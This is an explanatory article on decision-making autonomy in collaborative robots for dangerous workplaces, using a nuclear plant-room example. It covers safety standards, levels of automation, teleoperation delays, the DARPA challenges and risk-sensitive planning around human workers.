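# Decision-making autonomy in collaborative robots for dangerous, unstructured workplaces: safety, human oversight and ergonomics

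## Collaborative robots, unstructured workplaces and what it means for a robot to decide

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot that works in a space it shares with people. Most cobots work in factories, where they tend machines or help with assembly. Others work beside people in places that are already dangerous, such as nuclear plants under demolition, tunnels, collapsed buildings and construction sites. Nobody can map or tidy these places in advance, so programmers can't specify every movement the robot should make. The robot has to make some choices itself, and a wrong choice can hurt the person next to it.

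### Out of the cage

For decades factories usually fenced off industrial robots while they ran, because an arm strong enough to place a car door repeats its program whether or not somebody is in the way. *"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996), by two engineers at Northwestern University with funding from the General Motors Foundation, describes a machine that workers pushed by hand. The simplest version had a single free-rolling wheel, a handle on top and a sensor that measured the worker's push. Its only motor steered the wheel. In open space the computer turned the wheel to follow the push, much as a caster turns under a piece of furniture. At the edge of a forbidden area it turned the wheel parallel to the boundary, and the worker felt the load slide as if along a hard wall. Even a faulty computer could not set the machine moving, because all the power came from the person.

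Three years later, Peshkin and Colgate (1999), in *Cobots*, distinguished their invention from autonomous industrial robots, which had to be isolated from people, and from teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls a machine from a distance. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016), the pair rejected powerful motors as too dangerous, though their later models did supply a little power. Other manufacturers then used the name for arms that move by themselves, which are closer to what the inventors had avoided. The safety of such an arm depends on its sensors, its software, limits on its speed and force, and what it is holding, rather than following from its mechanics.

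That last dependence explains why the main international safety standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), whose second part is ISO 10218-2, reserves "collaborative" for the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, load, program and surrounding machinery. An arm gripping a hot metal bolt presents a different risk from the same arm gripping a box of paper tissues. The American edition, which the trade association A3 (2025) published that September, adopts the international text. Buyers and sellers still talk about cobots, although the label doesn't establish whether people are safe beside the machine. The research firm Omdia counted nearly 150,000 shipped in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive.

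### The dangers of the place and the dangers of the robot

An unstructured environment is a workplace whose layout, objects and people's movements nobody can fix or fully know in advance. A factory is more structured, even when its robot arm has no fence, because engineers fix the height of the table, the position of the parts and the line on the floor where people stand. A construction site has drawings but changes by the hour, and a collapsed building is less structured still because its drawings no longer match what is there.

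One example of an unstructured workplace is a contaminated plant room at a nuclear site under demolition. Two workers in protective suits cut old pipework into lengths. A robot with an arm on a wheeled base picks up the pieces and carries them to a waste container near the door. A supervisor outside the contaminated area watches through the robot's cameras, over a radio link that sometimes drops out. The drawings of the room are decades old, and the hoses and offcuts on the floor move from hour to hour.

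The room exposes workers to radiation and contaminated dust. Hot cutting can start a fire, and a weakened pipe support can give way overhead. These dangers exist without the robot and are the reason for bringing one, since workers don't have to carry the pipes it carries. But the robot adds dangers of its own, because it can run into somebody, trap a hand against a wall or drop its load.

The robot can also cause harm by bringing a harmless load into contact with something that makes it dangerous, for example when a steel pipe it is carrying touches a live cable in the plant room. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, called these "object interaction hazards" and argued that neither research nor the standards of the time dealt with them. They are a particular problem in unstructured workplaces, because in a factory cell an engineer can remove the cable.

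Industrial standards deal mainly with the hazards the robot itself poses, and they rest on assumptions that don't hold in the plant room. ISO 10218-2 excludes hazards related to nuclear environments, ionising radiation and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, and all three exclusions apply to the pipe-carrying robot. The standard also excludes underground use and potentially explosive surroundings, so many tunnels fall outside its scope.

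Protecting workers from the robot can also expose them to more danger from the workplace. The classic protection is to stop the robot, which in a factory only interrupts production. In the plant room, stopping it can increase the workers' radiation dose, which is the dose rate multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose each worker receives 0.5 millisieverts an hour. If the robot stops in the only exit without touching anyone and holds both workers inside for twelve minutes, each receives an extra 0.1 millisieverts.

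A dangerous workplace can also damage the robot. Radiation can degrade its metal structure, the plastic insulation on its wiring and the lubricant in its joints, and can disrupt its electronics, according to *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper from RAIN, a British research programme on robotics and artificial intelligence for the nuclear industry. This damage can make the robot itself hazardous, for example if a brake fails partway through the day.

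### Reacting, adapting and deciding

Many machines operate without direct human control, but most of them do not make decisions. The RAIN white paper distinguishes three kinds of system. An automatic system follows a program that links inputs to reactions, which suits predictable and repetitive work. An adaptive system uses feedback to keep a quantity at its target value, and engineers can describe its behaviour with differential equations. An autonomous system chooses among many possible actions based on its own priorities and goals, often with uncertain information. A thermostat switches the heating on and off without human help, but it does not make a decision in this sense.

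The paper's second example is a vacuum cleaner. An automatic cleaner follows the same path around the room every time. An adaptive one spends longer where the floor is dirtiest. An autonomous one might do either of those things, or might not clean at all because somebody is asleep or the house will be empty tomorrow. In the plant room, an arm that repeats one recorded lift is automatic, and a gripper that tightens as a wet pipe slips is adaptive. A robot that leaves a pipe because a worker is kneeling beside it, and fetches a different one, has made a decision.

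The boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. The thermostat could count as automatic or adaptive, and the paper explains decisions partly by "intelligence and situational understanding", which are no easier to define. The example of the sleeping householder gives a better test. An adaptive machine varies how it performs an action, whereas an autonomous one varies which action it performs and can choose to do nothing. Decisional autonomy is therefore a robot's capacity to choose its own goals, plans or actions within a task, and not only to carry out or adjust a prescribed motion. People still decide that the pipes should be removed, and the robot chooses smaller goals within that task, such as which pipe to move next.

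Other definitions stress independence over choice. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and separates it from artificial intelligence. This distinction is useful because a robot can choose between actions using a few handwritten rules, without any learning. But independence is a poor guide to how much a machine decides. A welding robot that repeats its program in an empty hall is very independent but makes no choices. The plant-room robot may make many choices while a supervisor watches each one. This is supervised autonomy, in which the robot decides and acts while a person monitors it and can approve, redirect or stop it.

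### A layer for decisions

The phrase "decisional autonomy" has a history in the robot architectures of LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse. An architecture here is a plan for dividing a robot's software into parts. *An Architecture for Autonomy* (1998), by Rachid Alami, Raja Chatila and colleagues, divides it into three levels. The functional level, at the bottom, processes sensor data and drives the motors. The execution level above it controls those functions and reacts quickly to events. The decision level, at the top, has a planner that works out a course of action and a software supervisor that follows its progress and responds when something goes wrong.

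For the plant-room robot, the top level might produce the instruction "take the short pipe by the valve to the container". The middle level turns this into driving, grasping and lifting in the right order, and the bottom level works out wheel speeds and joint movements many times a second. This split lets the planner take seconds to work out a route without delaying the motor controller, which needs new commands much more often. The design has lasted. *Decision-Making and Skill-based architectures for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Albore, 2024) presents a decision layer, an executive layer and a functional layer in much the same arrangement.

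The laboratory's work on teams of drones gave "decisional autonomy" a more exact meaning. The phrase appears in the title of Gancet and Lacroix (2004), *Embedding heterogeneous levels of decisional autonomy in multi-robot systems*. *Decision making in multi-UAVs systems* (Lacroix, Alami and colleagues, 2007) contrasted it with operational autonomy. A drone with operational autonomy receives a finished sequence of tasks and carries it out. Decisional autonomy, in a team of robots, covers four abilities: sharing out tasks, turning a mission into an executable plan, coordinating with the other robots, and supervising the plan as it runs.

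Lacroix and colleagues graded robots from 1 to 5 by how many of these abilities they had on board. At level 1 a drone executes single tasks on request from a central station. At level 2 it manages a sequence of tasks, and at level 3 it can also synchronise with other drones. The large gap is between levels 3 and 4, where planning moves from the central station to the drones. At level 5 the drones can also reassign tasks among themselves. The designers still required that a human operator be able to take control of any drone at any level, down to its individual motions.

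Some sources use the term more broadly. The European robotics roadmap, quoted in Gianni's (2017) lecture *Decisional Autonomy*, starts its range with a simple motion that stops in response to a sensor reading, which counts as an automatic reaction under the RAIN definitions.

Working with people complicates a robot's decision layer more than working with other robots does. Devin, Milliez and colleagues (2016), in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture...*, warned that a robot which treats people only as moving obstacles will be dangerous to them, or at least unpleasant. Their software separately estimates what each person can see and believes, and updates the plan when someone does something unexpected. If a person and the robot both reach into the same space, the robot waits. They conceded that robots were still far from acting fluently together with people.

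### Levels and stages

A different tradition began with the person at the controls. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale for dividing a decision between a human and a computer. Its familiar short form has ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
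3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and disregards the person.

The drone levels measure which abilities are on board, while this scale measures who makes the final decision. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most over a bad radio link, because a level 5 robot acts only if the supervisor approves, and a level 6 robot acts unless the supervisor objects. If the link fails just after the robot has proposed a route between the two workers, a level 5 robot stays where it is and a level 6 robot sets off.

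One number cannot describe a whole robot, however. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages and let each have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The plant-room robot could plausibly have a profile like this:

| Stage | What happens in the plant room | The robot's share |
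|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Cameras, a laser scanner and a radiation detector record the room | High: they run without a request |
| Analysing it | Software marks pipes, people and free floor | High, though the supervisor can correct a label |
| Deciding | The robot proposes the next pipe, and the supervisor approves it | Low to middling |
| Acting | The robot drives, grips and lifts | High once it has approval |

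Raising only the third row leaves the robot looking the same, with the same arm and sensors, but it now picks its own pipes. Conversely, a remotely driven robot may carry out every command by itself but decide nothing, and a monitoring system may analyse a room very well but have no arm to act with.

### What the plant-room robot could decide

Five decisions recur on every trip, and people could keep any of them or hand it over.

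The first decision is which route to take. The shortest route to the container may pass between a worker and the door, while the longer one takes more time and crosses more hoses. A supervisor could draw the path on a screen, or the robot could choose it and revise it as conditions on the floor change.

Another decision is where to grip the pipe and whether to lift it at all. An old pipe may be heavier at one end or still contain liquid. The supervisor can mark a grasping point in the camera image, but the worker who cut the pipe may have better information than the supervisor or the robot.

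When a robot decides whether to approach a worker, it has to take into account what the worker is doing. A worker halfway through a cut has both hands on a saw and little attention to spare. The robot could wait for the worker to wave it over, or it could judge from the worker's posture that the cut is finished, but that judgment could be wrong.

A robot that needs permission to stop is plainly dangerous, so when to stop seems the easiest decision to hand over to it. The robot may also have to choose where to stop, because the nearest point is not always the safest. Stopping there might leave a pipe hanging in the air or the robot's base blocking the exit.

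The last decision is when to ask for help, and it affects all the others. A robot that asks about every pipe leaves the supervisor with most of the work of remote control, but if it never asks, it must decide alone in cases its designers did not foresee. The robot needs some measure of its own uncertainty to ask at the right moment, and a safe action to take when the link is down.

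## Why fixed programs and remote control are not enough

The two established ways to use a robot without letting it decide much are to program its movements in advance, as factories do, and to have a person steer it from a distance. In an unstructured workplace, a programmed robot encounters objects nobody planned for, while a remote operator sees too little, reacts too late and has too much to watch.

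### Programs and changing layouts

To program a robot to lift a pipe, an engineer needs to know the pipe's position and size and the space around it. At old nuclear sites, people often don't even have a list of what is there. In a chapter of *Robots Operating in Hazardous Environments* (Canbolat, 2017), Naresh Marturi and colleagues describe the clean-up at Sellafield in north-west England, where 69,600 cubic metres of older waste have to go into 179,000 storage containers. Early record-keeping was loose, so nobody knows what many of the existing containers hold, and an engineer can't write a program to lift the contents until someone has looked inside. Operators have to cut the containers open and sort the contents to avoid filling expensive high-level containers with low-level waste.

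Even a good map of a workplace goes out of date. In *Generalized Behavior Framework for Mobile Robots Teaming With Humans in Harsh Environments*, Avram, Baraldo and Valente describe software they designed for robots in large industrial plants. They assumed that the robot already had a map of the plant, but still expected that workers, vehicles and changes to the surroundings could make it inaccurate at any time.

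A rehearsed movement can fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in practice. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collects reports from teams in a 2015 competition for disaster robots. The winning team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. Several teams had built replicas of the course and tested on them at length, but movements that were reliable on the replicas failed on the real course.

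Adaptive control deals with some unexpected conditions. For example, a gripper can tighten its hold on a wet pipe without a new plan. But if the pipe is still bolted to the wall, pulling harder is the wrong response, and a person or the robot has to choose a different action.

### Three metres too late

That somebody could be a remote operator, if the commands arrive in time. Suppose the supervisor is driving the plant-room robot at 1 metre per second over a radio link with a 2-second round trip, and a worker steps into its path. The picture takes one second to reach the supervisor, who needs another second to react, and the stop command takes one more second to reach the robot. By then the robot has travelled 3 metres and is only starting to brake.

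In general the distance is *d = v(T + t)*, where *v* is the robot's speed, *T* the round-trip delay and *t* the operator's reaction time. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 4.5 metres in those three seconds. The two would have to start more than 7.5 metres apart to avoid a collision, and many plant rooms are smaller than that.

The supervisor could shorten the distance by driving more slowly, but workers waiting for the robot to pass would then spend longer in the radiation. To keep the distance down to half a metre, the robot could go no faster than about 0.17 metres per second, and a 10-metre trip to the waste container would take a minute instead of ten seconds.

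A better link helps up to a point. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) reports measurements between two institutions about 760 kilometres apart, connected over the public internet. Commands took about 10 milliseconds to arrive and compressed video about 68. The researchers had to add a delay of 3 seconds to imitate a robot on the Moon. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) describes the earlier 2013 trials of the same disaster-robot competition, where the organisers alternated between minutes of good and bad connection. During the bad minutes, each message took at least half a second in each direction.

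| Link | Delay there and back | Distance covered at 1 m/s, with 1 s of human reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet, 760 km | about 0.08 s | 1.1 m |
| 2013 trials, bad minute | 1 s | 2 m |
| Plant-room example | 2 s | 3 m |
| Simulated Moon link | 3 s | 4 m |

Even with the best link in the table, the robot travels more than a metre before a remote operator can stop it, because the operator's reaction time accounts for most of the delay. A person beside the robot can step, stumble or reach out faster than anyone outside can respond, so either the robot or that person has to trigger the stop.

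The table also shows that the material between the operator and the robot matters more than the distance. Concrete and rock can weaken a signal over a few dozen metres far more than the internet does over hundreds of kilometres. This delays what the operator sees and reduces how much they see. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a system that sends the operator about 34 million bits a second so that they can see and feel through a robot's body. Indoors at the 2015 disaster-robot finals, the only continuous link carried 9,600 bits a second, roughly 3,500 times less.

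### The 2015 finals

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised that competition. It wanted supervised autonomy that non-experts could use and that would keep working over slow, low-bandwidth or intermittent links, so it deliberately degraded the links. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), an account by a German team, a robot inside the mock building could send large amounts of data only in one-second bursts. Between bursts, the team received only one 160 × 120 pixel image per second.

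Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three teams finished all eight, in 44 minutes 28 seconds, 50 minutes 26 seconds and 55 minutes 15 seconds (The Robot Report). Calvert (2026), whose thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* came from the laboratory that placed second, estimates that an able-bodied person would need less than five minutes.

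The robots made few decisions themselves. Atkeson and colleagues found that none was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Typically, an operator marked the valve or door handle in an image, and the software worked out the steps and kept the robot balanced. The operator could correct individual footsteps. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* reported that a team in a garage on the other side of the fairground made all the high-level decisions.

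This arrangement was slow when the link was poor. Calvert recalls that teams relying on a person to line up objects with the robot's scans had to wait through several blackouts. Sudden link failures also caused problems. The robot CHIMP lost contact while driving, where the organisers had promised full communications, and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues remark that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself. Their own robot stood in front of the stairs without contact for at least six minutes because nobody had programmed it to do anything else.

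Remote control could still work over degraded links, though. After the 2013 trials, DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, told Communications of the ACM that the better half of the teams had made substantial progress even in the minutes when the link was degraded, more than the organisers had expected. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, reports that most teams coped with the even lower bandwidth of 2015 by sending high-level commands and giving up on steering with force feedback. This left the robots to make small, urgent decisions themselves.

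### One supervisor underground

DARPA's next competition of this kind, the Subterranean Challenge, went further and allowed only one human supervisor per team to communicate with the robots. At the final in September 2021, in a cavern in Kentucky, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects such as backpacks, mannequins and pockets of gas. The course combined tunnels, caves and mock urban rooms, and the teams had no map of it.

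*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari et al., 2022) describes the winning run, in which four walking robots together covered about 1.7 kilometres and found 23 objects. A second team also scored 23, but CERBERUS won because it had reported its last object earlier.

The winning team's supervisor gave each robot an area and a time limit. The robot chose where to explore, planned its own path and decided when to move on to another unexplored edge of the map. It could spend 5 to 13 minutes out of radio range before it had to turn back and report. The team therefore planned for long stretches without the continuous, fast link that *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) had listed as essential however autonomous the robot.

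Some decisions stayed with the supervisor, who filtered the robots' reports and chose which to submit. In a practice run, a robot would not go down a staircase because its laser scanner had not detected the bottom, and the supervisor had to send it down. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a similar reliance on the supervisor in the third-placed team, MARBLE. Its supervisor launched four robots in an average of 41 seconds each, then spotted and scored five objects on video that the robots' detectors had missed.

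Relying on one person's attention was also the weak point. A badly set gas threshold made one CERBERUS robot send 30 carbon dioxide reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to check them while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. If the supervisor had also had to steer all four legged robots, they would have stood still for most of the hour.

Autonomy also failed. Late in the winning run, the team launched a flying robot to explore the upper part of the cave, but it explored the launch area instead because the software had no way to mark that space as off limits. A safety pilot had to land it by hand. *CERBERUS* (2022), which covers the team's earlier rounds, describes a bug that repeatedly made a robot return home until the supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration and set every waypoint manually.

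These results are good evidence that robots in unmapped places with poor communication links need to make some decisions themselves. An operator in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), who had to watch a search without intervening, thought they could have added only high-level guidance. The competition is much weaker evidence about collaborative robots, because nobody was working beside the machines. In 2015, Atkeson and colleagues could safely poke their own robot with a stick, but they needed rubber gloves and two emergency stops to touch it because it ran on 480 volts.

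### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots have since become much faster at the physical tasks. Doors are a convenient measure because many laboratories have tested robots on them. According to Calvert's thesis, a supervised humanoid in 2015 took 9 minutes 23 seconds to get through a pull door and 7 minutes 40 seconds to get through a push door. DoorMan, a learned control program that Xue and colleagues presented in 2025, averaged 15.4 seconds and succeeded in 83% of attempts. It beat expert teleoperators using the same underlying controller.

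The improvement is smaller than it appears from those two figures. In 2015 NimbRo's crew completed the door task in 27 seconds on its second attempt, using a wheeled robot. The video link was good because the door stood outside the building. Much of the time in the slow runs was spent making a humanoid robot walk.

Newer robots differ in which decisions they make themselves. People choose DoorMan's task and train the program for it, and the program then chooses every movement from camera images. It runs on a desktop computer, so it still fails if the link to the robot fails. Alex, the humanoid in Calvert's thesis, carries its decision software on board. People write out the possible actions and the conditions for each, and the robot locates the door, selects the action that fits and tries again if its grasp fails. In 2026 it walked through doors and sorted objects between tables in tens of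 seconds, without waiting for an operator at each step. Its developers also adapted it to an ordinary break-room door.

Schulze and colleagues reported in 2025 on a wheeled robot with a longer record outside the laboratory. It ran errands for people in an elderly-care home and a university office building, carrying items and messages, opening closed doors and taking the lift. According to Calvert's summary, it completed 88.6% of 79 runs in one building and 80% of 40 runs in the other. Failing one run in five is a nuisance in an office corridor, but a robot that fails in the doorway of the plant room shuts in two workers.

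None of these three robots was working in radiation, rubble or heavy dust, so their success rates can't be carried over to a nuclear site or a mine. Their results do allow a partial test of what Avram and colleagues predicted in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* in 2022, that AI would take years to match people's ability to make decisions, especially in unstructured places.

The prediction has held up poorly for short, well-defined actions. Three years later, a program outperformed skilled people at choosing how to reach for a door handle, turn it and walk through. But Avram and colleagues were mainly concerned with judgment, such as planning a repair, noticing that a plant is behaving oddly or deciding whether the work is good enough. Their design let the robot question a worker's judgment only when the danger was high and the worker was, for example, injured or unresponsive.

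A legged robot tested in 2024 got through a pull door in all 20 attempts and a push door in 18 of 20. It failed twice because it caught on parts of the door frame that were missing from the simulation in which it had learned. Old buildings are full of such parts, and learned skills can still fail in conditions their designers didn't anticipate. A door test also doesn't measure judgment in dangerous places, such as whether a robot can tell that a pipe support is about to give way. The prediction was therefore wrong about skills but remains largely untested on judgment of this kind.

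### The case against letting the robot decide

If a machine's decisions are hard to predict, the safest course may be to avoid the need for them. There are three serious ways to do this, each better than autonomy in some situations.

Keeping people out of a robot's workspace prevents it from hitting them. Much of the waste at Sellafield is too dangerous for people to approach, so operators work from behind lead glass more than a metre thick. In an example from Marturi and colleagues, operators pressed buttons to move each joint of a demolition robot. This is slow, and it is hard to judge depth through the glass, but a mistake damages equipment rather than a person. When the room is sealed and machines can complete the whole task, it is very difficult to argue for any other approach.

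Keeping people out of a dangerous area fails when the task still needs human hands, or when the goal is to reach a person, as in a collapsed building. It can also fail partway through a task if the robot needs rescuing. At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, many robots fell or got stuck and people had to free them. Atkeson and colleagues considered a disaster robot useless if humans have to rescue it, and judged that none of the competitors could have handled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear site.

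Engineers can restructure a site to resemble a factory by clearing the floor, fixing rails, attaching markers to objects and installing radio relays. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) notes that autonomy for repetitive work in fixed, simple surroundings is generally considered a solved problem. For a site that will stay in use for years, such as a waste store or a finished stretch of tunnel, restructuring is probably a better investment than a smarter robot.

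Adding structure to a workplace makes less sense where the work itself destroys that structure, as demolition does. People may also have to enter the hazardous area to install it. Suppose two fitters spend four hours in the plant room installing rails, at 0.5 millisieverts an hour, and receive 4 millisieverts between them. If the rails then save each of the two regular workers six minutes a shift, their combined dose falls by 0.1 millisieverts a shift. Offsetting the fitters' dose would take 40 shifts, and the pipes the rails served may be gone by then.

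NimbRo is the best argument for keeping a skilled operator. Its crew solved seven of the eight tasks at the 2015 finals in 34 minutes, while the next fastest team with seven took 48. They operated a large switch at the first attempt without having practised on one. A preprogrammed cutting movement left part of the wall in place because the robot was standing at the wrong angle. The program had no step for dealing with this, but an operator noticed and used the arm to break the rest away. Unstructured workplaces demand this kind of improvisation.

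The crew was large, however, with separate operators for the arms and wheels and others in support, and they had trained on their own controls but still made mistakes. In the second run, an operator's error cut short the robot's exit from the car. In a later laboratory test with unlimited bandwidth, the operator drove the robot's arm into its own base in one of eleven attempts to join two hoses. Atkeson and colleagues found major operator errors in all of the top six teams. They came to regard operators as the source of both the robots' successes and many of their failures, so leaving decisions to a tired person instead of a machine doesn't make a robot predictable.

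Teleoperation therefore works best when the link is good, the robot moves slowly, the task is unusual and nobody stands within reach. Combining the operator's commands with the robot's own can reduce the effect of delay. But when a worker is 2 metres away, even an excellent operator cannot react in time, and if the link drops, the robot has no operator. A teleoperated robot must therefore still be able to stop by itself, and in the plant room it must also choose where to stop.

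### Whose danger falls, and whose rises

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* advises employers to prioritize automating harmful tasks, even where that costs more. It also says that any harm from autonomous robots in hazardous places is likely to fall mostly on workers. The same robot may protect one worker and endanger another.

Suppose three workers clear the plant room, each spending an hour there per shift at 0.5 millisieverts an hour, and the robot replaces the one who carries the pipes. The team's combined dose falls from 1.5 to 1 millisievert per shift because one fewer person is exposed. The other two receive the same dose as before, unless the robot speeds up their work, and they now share the floor with a heavy machine that chooses its own route.

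## How the robot turns sensor data into a decision, and where this fails

Suppose the plant-room robot has picked up a length of pipe and can take two routes to the container. The short route passes close behind a worker kneeling at a valve. The long route goes around the far side of the room and crosses more hoses. The robot chooses between them in six steps, which it repeats as it moves.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
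|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser reflections, the turning of wheels and joints | Images, distances and angles |
| Estimating the scene | Those measurements and any existing map | Objects and people, with positions and labels |
| Predicting the worker | The worker's position, speed, posture and tool | Probabilities for what the worker does in the next few seconds |
| Choosing a plan | The predictions, the possible actions and their costs | A route and an order of actions |
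| Acting | The plan | Motor commands and movement |
| Checking | New measurements and the result the plan predicted | Continue, replan or stop |

Each step relies on the output of the previous step and usually cannot detect errors in that output. A small sensing error can therefore lead to a bad choice of route.

### From measurements to a prediction

The robot's laser scanner uses reflected light to measure distance. Dust from the cutting scatters some of that light, and a pipe rack hides the worker's legs. The scanner outputs a cloud of points with a gap where the legs should be.

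The next piece of software has to turn the points into objects. In Devin and colleagues' system, a camera might provide a mug's coordinates and orientation, which the software translates into a fact such as "the mug is next to the bottle". In the plant room, the facts might be that the worker is beside the valve and facing away from the robot.

A planner can use such facts more easily than thousands of points, but they leave out how certain the software is. If the software is 70% sure that the worker is facing away, the planner receives only "facing away", without the probability. Here the software also places the worker 20 centimetres too far from the short route, because the legs are missing from the sensor data.

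Devin and colleagues' software predicts what a person will do by inferring their intention. For each intention the person might have, it computes what a rational person with the same beliefs about the room would do next, and compares this with what the person actually does. For example, a worker reaching for a saw is probably about to cut and will stay put, while a worker who hasn't noticed the robot may step back into its path. The method can only recognise intentions that its designers have modelled, so it is of little use when somebody stumbles or recoils from hot metal.

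Predictions of a worker's position also become less accurate the further ahead the robot looks. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) sets out the standard calculation, in which uncertainty grows at every step until a new measurement arrives. In a simple version, if the typical error is *σₓ* in the worker's position and *σᵥ* in their speed, the typical error in the predicted position after *t* seconds is √(*σₓ*² + *σᵥ*²*t*²). If *σₓ* is 5 centimetres and *σᵥ* is 0.3 metres per second, this error is about 0.3 metres after one second and 0.9 metres after three. To be roughly 95% sure of avoiding the worker three seconds ahead, the robot would have to keep clear of a band 3.6 metres wide.

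Suppose the robot estimates a 1% chance that the worker will step back into the short route, but the true chance is 3%. The estimate is too low because the robot is wrong about where the worker is.

### Average costs and worst cases

Planning under uncertainty uses four elements. A *state* describes the situation, such as where the robot, the pipe and the workers are. An *action* is something the robot can do. *Probabilities* describe how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. A *cost* measures how bad a result is and can combine time, energy and injury.

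A rule that assigns an action to every state is a policy, written *π*. In the formulation Trautman uses, the best policy has the lowest expected cost:

*J(π) = E[c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_T, a_T) + c(s_{T+1})]*

Here *s* is the state and *a* the action at each moment, the last term is the cost of the final state, and *E* is an average weighted by probability. Sensors don't reveal the true state, so a full version of the calculation also uses probabilities over states. The robot then carries out only the beginning of its plan, takes new measurements and recalculates.

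Suppose the short route has a penalty of 10 if the worker stays put and 1,000 if the worker steps back and the robot hits them. The long route always has a penalty of 30. If the robot estimates a 1% chance that the worker steps back, the expected penalty of the short route is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9, so the robot takes it.

Averaging makes sense for costs that even out over many trips, such as battery charge. It is harder to defend for injuries, because the time saved on other trips does not help a worker who is hurt. A more cautious planner can minimise the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, up to a chosen percentage of all outcomes. On the short route, the worst 5% of trips consist of the 1% that end in a collision and another 4% that go normally, so their average cost is (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 208. The long route still costs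 30, so a robot using this measure takes it.

| Chance that the worker steps back | Short route, mean | Short route, worst 5% | Long route, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, the robot's estimate | 19.9 | 208 | 30 |
| 3%, the true chance | 39.7 | 604 | 30 |

The sensing error changes the decision of the robot that uses the mean, which would have taken the long route if it had the correct probability. The cautious robot, which uses the worst-5% measure, makes the same choice in both rows. With these values, the first robot switches to the long route once the chance of a collision passes about 2%, while the cautious robot switches at about 0.1%. The cautious robot can rarely predict the worker well enough to establish that the chance is below 0.1%, so it will seldom use the short route.

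Neither measure determines how bad an injury is, so someone had to choose the figure of 1,000. If they had chosen 3,000, even the mean would favour the long route under the 1% estimate.

The robot gives no weight to a harm that nobody has specified, such as letting the pipe touch a live cable. Ertle addressed this with software that predicts the situations an action could lead to and rates their risk before the robot chooses, using general rules about dangerous combinations of objects. Ertle demonstrated the approach in simulations and a robot experiment, but expected that the rules could be incomplete and explored ways for the robot to learn more of them.

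### Acting and checking

The robot that uses the mean sets off along the short route. Its software turns the plan into wheel speeds and joint commands, but the robot never moves exactly as planned. A wheel slips on a wet hose, the robot ends up 10 centimetres to one side, and the far end of the pipe swings closer to the worker than the plan allowed.

In the last step, the robot compares what has happened with what should have happened. Devin and colleagues' software does this by checking the conditions each action depends on, such as whether the route is still clear. If the worker stands up and comes fully into the scanner's view, the robot can correct its estimate and back away.

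Checking an estimate against new measurements works less well when they contain the same error. As long as the rack hides the worker's legs, the second estimate will match the first and seem to confirm it. A scanner on the other side of the robot would be a better check because the rack doesn't block its view. For the same reason, engineers often add separate software or hardware that can block a command without relying on the planner.

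### Strategies for unpredictable people

A planner that minimises expected loss needs a probability for everything the worker might do. Alternatively, it can treat the job as a game and look for a "winning" strategy, one that finishes the task whatever the worker does.

Often no plan can guarantee that the robot will complete its task. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to grasp a bin while a person can always move the bin first. A conventional program reports failure and the robot does nothing. The paper aims to have the robot make a sensible attempt instead.

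In Muvvala and colleagues' model, the robot and the person take turns, and the robot tries to complete its task using as little energy as possible. One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well against every possible human behaviour and better against at least one. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy dominates it. Giving up isn't admissible in the bin example, because trying does just as well if the person interferes and better if they don't. Muvvala and colleagues proved that an admissible strategy always exists.

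However, some admissible strategies are too optimistic. In one example, a strategy costs 1 if the person cooperates but may otherwise never finish, while another finishes at a cost of at most 10 whatever the person does. Both are admissible because each does better than the other against some behaviour. The researchers therefore defined "admissible winning" strategies, which guarantee success whenever possible and otherwise still try to succeed. In a simulated grid, a robot with 5 units of energy could reach its goal only if the other player cooperated. With 12 units, it could take a longer route that always worked.

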